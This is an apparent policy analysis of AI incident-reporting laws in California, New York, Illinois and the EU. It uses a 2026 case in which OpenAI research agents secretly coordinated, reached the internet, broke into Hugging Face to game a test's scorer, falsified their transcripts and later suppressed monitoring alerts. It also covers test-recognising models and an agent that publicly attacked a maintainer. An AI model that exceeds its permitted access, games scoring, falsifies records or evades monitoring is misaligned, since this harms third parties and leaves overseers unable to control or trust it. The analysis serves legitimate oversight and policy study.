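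Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier list with the four alternatives in SB 53. Increased risk without harm must now be reported in New York only if a model has also deceived its developer, under the same conditions as in California.

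New York kept a shorter deadline for frontier developers, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer probably cannot wait for its own determination, though a company might argue that it can. If it could, the reference to reasonable belief would be almost pointless, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

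Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny. The state's freedom of information law will not cover the reports, even after the office passes them to another government body. As in California, the public may report incidents, but only large developers face a penalty for failing to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

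The office may also make rules to implement the Act. DWT notes that SB 53 gives California's responsible agency no such general authority. New York could therefore explain what a material increase in catastrophic risk means. Under Section 1429, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would support safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask developers for regular figures on how often their models evade monitoring, without waiting for an incident. A developer might object that the section lets the office consider such requirements but not impose them, and nobody can test either argument before the Act takes effect.

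### Illinois and a possible federal rule

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four alternatives and the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the words "a single incident". It also sets a 72-hour deadline, but with only one starting point, when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, so a company cannot argue that it may wait for its own formal determination.

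The developer must send its report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. As in the other states, the report is exempt from disclosure under public-records law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its other duties start a year later.

DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. A company can use one definition to assess an incident for every state and will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. But the shared definition also leaves the same gaps in each state. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is injured, all three states may learn of it only if the company volunteers the information.

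A federal rule could replace these duties. DWT reports that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. California and New York also allow their regulators to designate federal reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and Illinois directs its agency to do so. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, though in New York it would still have to send the state a copy of each report.

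### The triggers compared

The four state triggers in the table apply in California, New York and Illinois. The 15-day deadline applies in California, and the 72-hour deadline will apply in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. "Aggregation" means adding smaller harms or events together to reach the threshold.

| Trigger | Event | Harm required | Deadline | Near misses | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
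| States: weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | 15 days or 72 hours | Excluded | No rule |
| States: catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Probably more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | 15 days or 72 hours | Excluded | Only harm from a single incident counts |
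| States: loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | 15 days or 72 hours | Excluded | No rule |
| States: deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days or 72 hours | Included if they meet the conditions | A pattern might count, but the risk must be of a single large incident |
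| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of rights obligations; or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for systemic-risk models | Excluded | No general rule; the Commission's draft considers scale for health and rights |

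## What happened when the incidents of 2026 met these rules?

SB 53 and the AI Act's reporting duty for models were both in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. In California, the agency that receives incident reports said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The activity began two months before the break-in. OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the server as a message board without authorisation. On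 26 May, an agent reached the internet.

An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and later rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. The company says the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the board or understand why messages between agents mattered. The evaluations then resumed.

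By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. They were taking a test of hacking skills, for which OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the days that followed on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the automated scorer into passing them.

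The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible. The agents were still moving through OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led to an investigation, and OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

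METR's evidence covers only part of this period. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July and excluded its own response and planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Because the transcripts were so long, the team left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so the totals of 1,200 and 700 are estimates. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for what its staff knew in May.

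### Which stages were below the threshold?

No regulator has published a ruling on the early stages, so the last column of this table applies the legal definitions to the known facts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Position under the incident triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Sub-threshold event; no harm to anyone |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission | Sub-threshold event; no known harm from the access itself |
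| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert | Sub-threshold event; the access was to an internal system |
| 4 July | Agents caused an outage of the package server | Sub-threshold event; OpenAI could rebuild the server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI notified the AI Office; California placed it below SB 53's threshold |
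| 13–19 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems | No injury, so probably outside SB 53; possibly a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice |

Each of the first four stages resembles a reportable loss of control in that agents did something OpenAI had tried to prevent, but the consequences stayed small or inside the company. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

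However, each stage was also an event with a date. A law that required developers to report near misses, such as an agent's escape onto the internet, could have covered the access on 26 May without referring to trends. But the events in May and June were minor, and the people who saw them did not recognise their importance. A reporting duty might have forced someone to record the events in one place, but only if staff had recognised them as reportable.

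### California's answer

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office told the news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the break-in failed to meet.

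Outside lawyers have tried to work it out. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena note that three of SB 53's four alternatives require actual harm, which leaves only the alternative for models that deceive their developer. They consider each of its conditions uncertain in this case:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve their tasks.
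- The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking skills.
- It is hard to show that the break-in demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Greater hacking ability makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

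The evidence of deception has become stronger since July, when public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The agents falsified them because they wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts.

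A regulator could argue that those records are part of a developer's monitoring, so falsifying them subverts that monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no plan to escape supervision. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published this evidence, so his answer may not have considered it. But even if everyone agreed that the agents had deceived OpenAI, the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met.

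The attack lasted about two and a half days, had an identifiable victim and left detailed logs, which are the features that make events attractive to legislators. According to the state, SB 53 still did not require a report. An event trigger can therefore miss a sudden event as well as a gradual change, and replacing event triggers with trend triggers would not solve that problem. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, the obstacle was how severe the harm must be before the law requires a report.

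OpenAI would also have had enough time to report. If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified and the 15-day period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to it, the deadline would have been 4 August. The company told the public two weeks before that.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover several other incidents, including those in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for privacy, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the reports are confidential.

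In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is closer to the deception alternative than the break-in was, because the agents were in use within the company. If they suppressed alerts by deceiving OpenAI, the remaining question would be whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or what the Office decided if it did.

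### One notification and two disputed cases in the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required it to. The notification does not prove this, because a company may also notify a regulator to be safe, particularly after the incident has become public. Either way, the AI Office received a formal report of an event that California's agency considered outside its own law.

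Two other incidents have caused more disagreement. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI filed no formal incident report on either, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). Independent security researchers made the RubyGems activity public in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI.

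The disagreement about RubyGems is partly factual. The researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a vulnerability. If OpenAI is right, there was probably nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, the incident may still not have been reportable, because an attempt that harmed nobody would be a near miss, which Article 3(49) excludes.

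Whether the harm to the German-language site was severe enough is open to dispute. Mission Local, citing Reuters, says the agents "hijacked" it. A regulator might borrow the Commission's draft test for property damage and argue that the site, full of agents' messages, could no longer serve its intended purpose, at least for a time. OpenAI could answer that the messages were a nuisance the owner could remove.

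Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also have a separate duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether that duty covers both cases would depend on whether there was a breach and whether it was serious. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, and that the Hugging Face incident appears to be the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, which suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. No regulator or court appears to have decided whether that reading is wrong.

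Even if the AI Office decided that OpenAI should have reported these incidents, fining the company could be difficult because the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. The Commission would have to argue that the failure to report continued after that date.

In early September, the Commission warned AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. Its spokesperson later said it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. The AI Act also allows the Commission to demand information from model providers, but Euractiv's account mentions no formal demand. In the RubyGems case, the AI Office was asking about an incident that outside researchers had already made public, and it could not have asked about one that nobody had disclosed.

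### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in and sent OpenAI subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general also issued one in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reports.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives as its legal bases section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Neither is part of SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes, so the first page alone does not rule out an argument based on SB 53.

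The main allegations do not depend on whether any incident was reportable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure conditions and monitored them closely, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. He also argues that its tests are a public nuisance because they endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

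In the complaint, Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This is his description of what the company told him, and the opening of the complaint does not define "lost control" or give dates for the cases. They could range from an agent ignoring a restriction for a minute to the Hugging Face attack.

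SB 53's loss-of-control provision applies only when the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times and have nothing to report under it. The count of 80 is also not enough to tell whether control is getting better or worse. That would require the dates of the incidents and the number of tests, since 80 failures in a thousand tests is a far higher rate than 80 in ten million.

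METR has counted 44 incidents at the main AI companies in which agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count and the figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI may use different definitions, so they are not directly comparable. But if OpenAI alone has had that many losses of control of any kind, public lists probably omit many incidents. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

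Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. He says the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted messages about selected incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this, telling Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

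The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters for any reporting deadline that runs from discovery.

An attorney general can subpoena internal messages and test results, while an incident report under SB 53 needs little more than a date and a short statement. But an attorney general has to know that there is something to investigate. In this case, Hugging Face and OpenAI had both made the break-in public, and four months later the state and OpenAI were still arguing over what the company had to hand over.

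### Proposals to widen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wants the law to require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development and to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. In *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), Constantin reports that OpenAI defines such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

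Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports one expert's view that such rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI itself says its new safeguards have added great cost and delay to its research. The possible benefit to OpenAI is a reason to examine the proposal's wording carefully, but it does not make the proposal a bad one.

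The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well, because the agents bypassed another company's security and obtained private data. The word "could" might also extend it to some near misses. But the definition would probably exclude most of what happened earlier, because the message board, the outage and the agents' later theft of OpenAI's credentials all involved OpenAI's own systems. The German-language site might not count either, unless the agents obtained confidential information from it.

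Adding a type of incident that requires no death, injury or billion-dollar loss would change the law more than extending it to models in training, which would not be enough on its own. SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, and the state did not say that the break-in fell outside the law because OpenAI was still testing the models.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the break-in and that the state could have triggered it in several ways. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits by independent third parties. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that under that bill, work on mandatory audits could have begun sooner and developers would have had a duty to prevent such incidents. Nobody can test these claims because the bill never became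 law, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made his. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Arnold and Llerena propose broader changes that would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. They would also base the duty to report on how much an event could teach the government or the public about AI risks, so unexpected behaviour and security failures would count. An agency with rulemaking power could then adjust the list of reportable events as it learned which ones mattered. These changes would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in and might have covered the first unauthorised access to the internet in May.

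These proposals would mainly add events to the list or lower the harm required. None would add a trend trigger. Arnold and Llerena come closest when they suggest periodic reports on unreleased models, which a regulator could compare with one another. But they recommend these reports mainly to reduce the burden on companies and remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. They do not propose that a change between reports should itself require action.

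OpenAI's investigation found changes of this kind. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common during such a run. OpenAI found both increases only afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with knowledge of the attack, so it is uncertain whether anyone could have measured them reliably in May. Even if a developer measured such an increase, the proposed amendments would not require it to report the increase until an agent did something on the list.

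## Why do event-based definitions miss harm that accumulates?

The amendments proposed for SB 53 would add events to a list, but an assessor would still judge each one separately. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, examined how such rules handle accumulating harm. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, applied them to ten documented incidents and then varied the facts.

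### The eight criteria

An assessor begins by asking whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the system belongs to an excluded field, such as defence. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, even if they have not yet harmed anyone:

- a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the weights of a model with serious potential for misuse leave the developer's control, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained;
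- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

For any other incident, the assessor checks whether it belongs to a pattern and then rates the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. A 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation. An incident with lower ratings can still qualify because of its effects abroad, for example if it has harmed people in two or more countries or caused permanent damage that affects other countries.

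Under the last criterion, the assessor issues an alert for a near miss if the event would have rated 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. An alert is a way to share information or offer support without starting a full international response.

### Ten incidents

Five incidents escalated, two led to alerts and the assessors discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
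|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm to critical infrastructure |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Security researchers reached an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss; Moltbook secured the data within hours |
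| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Harm across borders, including reported deaths |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Limited harm, but a hazard if many agents did the same |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| AI targeting systems used by the Israeli military | Discard | Military use |
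| School shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user whose chats OpenAI's systems had flagged | Discard | AI not judged to be a cause |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 harm when grouped |
| Websites planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 harm |

Small changes in the facts would have changed several results. If investigators had confirmed that an AI model helped with the ricin, the case would have gone straight to escalation. Moltbook's database contained about 1.5 million access tokens, and if someone had used them to move money, the alert would have become an escalation.

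The criteria worked best for separate, severe events in which the assessors could trace what the AI had done. They worked less well for accumulating harm, partly because the usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues found this almost impossible to determine for a single chatbot conversation, since a user's distress may have many causes. They suggest also checking whether a type of interaction produces harm at a higher rate than a baseline. The Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act uses much the same test, so companies in the EU would face the same difficulty.

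The cases were chosen to cover different risks and awkward facts, so the share that escalated is weak evidence about incidents in general. The planted stories were also part of the Russian influence campaign, so there are closer to nine independent cases than ten. The assessors discarded the military case even though their written criteria list no excluded fields. They estimated its harm at level 5, so six cases would have escalated if they had followed the criteria as written.

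### What grouping does to the deepfake case

Thousands of users, acting independently, posted the Grok images on the social network X in January 2026, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. An assessor who took the images one at a time would rate each below 4. A typical image would also involve no weapon, stolen weights or loss of control, and its victim would be in one country, so the assessor would discard it.

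The pattern criterion lets an assessor combine incidents that share a root cause and happen close together. The cause can be technical (such as a shared model or dataset), a capability (different models behave in the same harmful way) or a context (such as similar products or a shared group of victims). The time limit is about 30 days for technical causes, 60 for contextual ones and 90 for capabilities, because links between companies take longer to find. The Grok images met these conditions, so the assessors treated them as one incident and rated their combined harm.

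The paper gives two accounts of what happened next. In the discussion, the combined images reach level 4 or 5, which is enough for escalation. In the detailed results, they stay at level 3, and the case escalates only because the harm had spread across borders, with regulators in twelve jurisdictions investigating. The detailed account is more consistent with the paper's criticism of the severity scale. The scale defines level 4 by tangible outcomes, which fit humiliation and distress poorly, and a harm that rates 3 in several categories still counts as a 3. The scale also makes no allowance for child victims, although minors were sexualised in nearly 10% of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered.

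Grouping matters on either account, because a single image would rarely harm people in several countries. But if the detailed results are right, the same number of images with victims in only one country would probably not have escalated. So a national law that required companies to group incidents would also need a severity scale that lets many small harms add up to a large one.

Grouping the images would not make them reportable under SB 53, because they fit none of its four alternatives. Grouping is more likely to help under the EU's fundamental-rights limb, because the Commission's draft for high-risk systems makes scale part of the test, and nobody can judge scale from one image.

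### Four design patterns

In the conference version of the study, Gomez and colleagues attribute missed incidents to four design patterns in existing rules. The longer paper lists three and discusses standing conditions separately.

Some definitions require confirmed harm even for risks that someone could detect earlier. SB 53 does this for stolen model weights, although the developer may never learn what the thief does with them. One proposal would require immediate escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the hazard and the harm. Escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm, which is a reason to keep the list of events that trigger it short.

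Rules that judge incidents one at a time miss cases like the deepfakes. The proposed solution also has a weakness, because slow harm can outlast its time limits. Suppose a developer's agents disable a monitoring tool in January, May and September. Even the 90-day limit would expire between events, so an assessor would see three unrelated minor events. The Russian campaign shows the same problem, because investigators linked some of its parts months or years later and the criteria provide no way to reopen an expired period. EU rules for financial firms, one of the models for the proposal, allow six months.

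A third fault is a threshold that nobody can test in practice. To apply the fundamental-rights part of the AI Act's definition, a company would first have to list the relevant legal obligations, decide what breaches each one and work out how a breach would appear in its own data. Under time pressure, companies may invent different thresholds or wait for proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and testing them on real incidents. They recognise, however, that precise figures exclude harm that falls just below them.

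The remaining pattern is to treat standing conditions as events. When the assessors applied their criteria to chatbot users' distress, they found that it would permanently meet the cross-border test. If regulators escalate such a condition indefinitely, escalation loses its meaning, and if they come to accept it as normal, they may not notice it getting worse. A proposed alternative, called tolerance-based monitoring, would make an abnormal change in the harm reportable.

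*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the research, also treats non-consensual deepfakes as a standing harm. This is reasonable, because people can keep making them after the first report. Grouping the cases might get the harm reported once, but a regulator would need a baseline to tell whether it had grown since.

### Data, definitions and triggers

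A trigger can work only if someone has defined the harm and has data that would reveal it. Gomez and colleagues describe data, definitions and triggers as three linked layers, in which a gap in either of the first two also disables the trigger.

Psychological harm from chatbots is hard to track. Chatbot companies have the conversations, while doctors and families see the breakdowns, and usually neither side can connect the two. Companies also define the harm differently. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a mental health crisis and Anthropic counts conversations that could "disempower" the user, so nobody can add or compare their figures. Regulators therefore have no common measure on which to set a limit.

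The paper uses the term "detection asymmetry" for the split between those who see a hazard and those who see the harm. In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The police could have investigated the danger but did not have the chats. The paper treats this asymmetry as an argument for mandatory reporting.

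More information sharing between developers would help regulators notice when several companies' models fail in the same way, but it would not have exposed the Russian campaign. Three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents. In one audit, the company NewsGuard found that ten major chatbots repeated false stories from the network of websites 33% of the time.

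Outsiders can also learn of an incident first, as Hugging Face, the victim, did with the July break-in. When a developer's staff gradually stop reviewing AI-written code, the company already has most of the relevant records, so access to data is a smaller problem there. The gap is in the legal definitions, because no law sets a minimum level of review.

### Checking the study against SB 53

Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on the ten incidents, but compared those criteria with SB 53 and the AI Act only by reading the laws. They did not work through all ten incidents under each legal definition. The five escalations therefore do not show how many of the incidents a company would have had to report, and the criticisms of SB 53 depend on how accurately Gomez and colleagues read it.

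The paper describes SB 53's rule on stolen weights inconsistently. In one passage a theft counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and in another it counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The narrower version is correct for developers' reports, according to the enacted text in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The broader one matches the whistleblower definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The paper cites that section as the source of the reporting duty, which probably explains the confusion.

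The mistake makes SB 53 look broader than it is, so correcting it strengthens the paper's argument that the law waits too long for harm.

The paper also mistakenly describes all of SB 53's definitions as framed around single incidents, when only those for catastrophe and deception have that limit. This slightly weakens its case, because a regulator has more room to argue for grouping incidents under the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, although the law doesn't require companies to group them.

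The paper also says that the espionage case crossed a red line under SB 53. But the case as described does not clearly meet any of the law's four alternatives, and the detailed results record no condition for immediate escalation.

### The only loss-of-control case

Only one of the ten incidents mainly tested the loss-of-control criterion. In February 2026, a coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. The assessors decided that this did not require immediate escalation because the developer could still intervene. But the criterion requires a confirmed ability to intervene, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. Another assessor could reasonably have escalated the case, and the paper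 acknowledges that judgements might differ.

The agent's attack was also a single act with a known victim, so it offers little evidence about control that weakens gradually. The study's findings on standing conditions are based mainly on psychological harm, where each affected user may suffer some harm that an assessor can add to a total.

An assessor using these criteria could have linked the early events at OpenAI in 2026 (the agents' message board, their unauthorised internet access and the server outage), since all three happened within eight weeks and involved the company's agents. But the combined harm would still have been close to zero, because nobody outside OpenAI was known to have suffered any. Grouping events adds up harm that has already happened, so it can miss a gradual loss of control, which may cause very little harm until it is far advanced. The near-miss criterion might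 have produced an alert if the assessor had recognised that the same behaviour could lead to a severe attack.

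## Which gradual losses of control would never have to be reported?

Control over AI can weaken without causing any harm for a regulator to add up. Inside an AI company, agents may break minor rules more often, staff may review less of the agents' work, and safety tests may become less informative. Across a society, people may lose influence over businesses, governments and culture that run increasingly on AI. Under the AI Act and SB 53, such a pattern can be:

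- never reportable, because neither the process nor the state it ends in meets the legal definition;
- reportable only at the end, because the definition covers a harm that the process may finally cause, but nothing earlier;
- arguably reportable, because a regulator could reasonably claim that the definition covers an earlier stage.

The gradual losses of control inside companies mostly become reportable only at the end, and the broadest society-wide ones never do. For the EU, this assumes that an agent used inside the company that developed it counts as an AI system, which a company could dispute.

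### Agents that break minor rules more often

An agent might open a file that its instructions forbid it to open, or claim to have run a test that it did not run. One such act usually does little damage. If such acts become more frequent, serious harm becomes more likely, and staff with limited time can investigate a smaller share of them.

Public figures from 2026, such as METR's list of 44 incidents and the more than 80 losses of control alleged at OpenAI, are mostly counts, not rates. OpenAI's finding that agents increasingly tested the limits of their environment during a training run is closer to a trend, but the company discovered it only after the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in February 2026 that all seven of its warning indicators had already appeared, in experiments and in products that people use. This is evidence that the behaviour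 occurs outside laboratories, but not that it is becoming more common.

In the EU, minor misconduct is reportable only once it leads to one of the four harms. In California, a developer whose agents openly ignore instructions has nothing to report until someone is injured or a catastrophe occurs. If the agents mislead the developer's monitoring, the deception alternative might apply earlier.

The company would answer that small lies do not materially increase catastrophic risk. The regulator's best reply is that SB 53 defines that risk to include incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, and a model that misleads its monitors more often each month is showing a growing ability to evade control. But the regulator would still have to connect this ability to a foreseeable incident large enough to be catastrophic under SB 53. That connection is plausible for an agent with hacking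 tools but weak for one that writes advertisements.

Legislators could define loss of control more broadly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, treats loss of control as a possible incident for the Department of Energy to evaluate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill's definition includes a system that acts against human instructions, changes its safety constraints without authorisation or subverts oversight. A reporting duty with that wording would cover many minor acts, but it could produce more reports than an agency could review. The agency would still need to know how many tasks the agents had performed to tell whether misconduct was becoming more common.

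### Staff who review less of the work

The share of work that humans review can shrink even if reviewers do as much as before. If a company's reviewers read 1,000 software changes every month while its AI agents' output grows from 2,000 to 10,000 changes a month, the reviewed share falls from a half to a tenth. The company could hire more reviewers, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that businesses that insist on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to competitors that hand more decisions to AI.

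METR's team was so short of time when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in that it left much of the analysis to AI agents. This was one investigation under unusual pressure, so it doesn't show how much of their agents' ordinary work developers check. To show that human review was declining, a company would have to record how many changes its agents made each month and how many a person read before they took effect. Neither law's definition of an incident requires companies to report those figures.

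A lower share of reviewed work is not necessarily dangerous, because reviewers may be concentrating on the riskiest changes, or automated checks may be catching more mistakes than people did. Control depends on whether staff could still find and reverse a serious error, and the share of reviewed work is only indirect evidence of that. A company could test it more directly by planting errors and timing how long its staff took to find them.

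Under both laws, the decline becomes reportable only at the end, for example if an unreviewed change caused a death. In California, a purely financial loss would probably not be reportable unless it amounted to a catastrophe.

### Models that recognise safety tests

Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently, which would make the results a poor guide. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the developer will measure misconduct in 8% of all tests. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate will fall to 1%. The developer might see this as an improvement, although the model behaves no better with real users.

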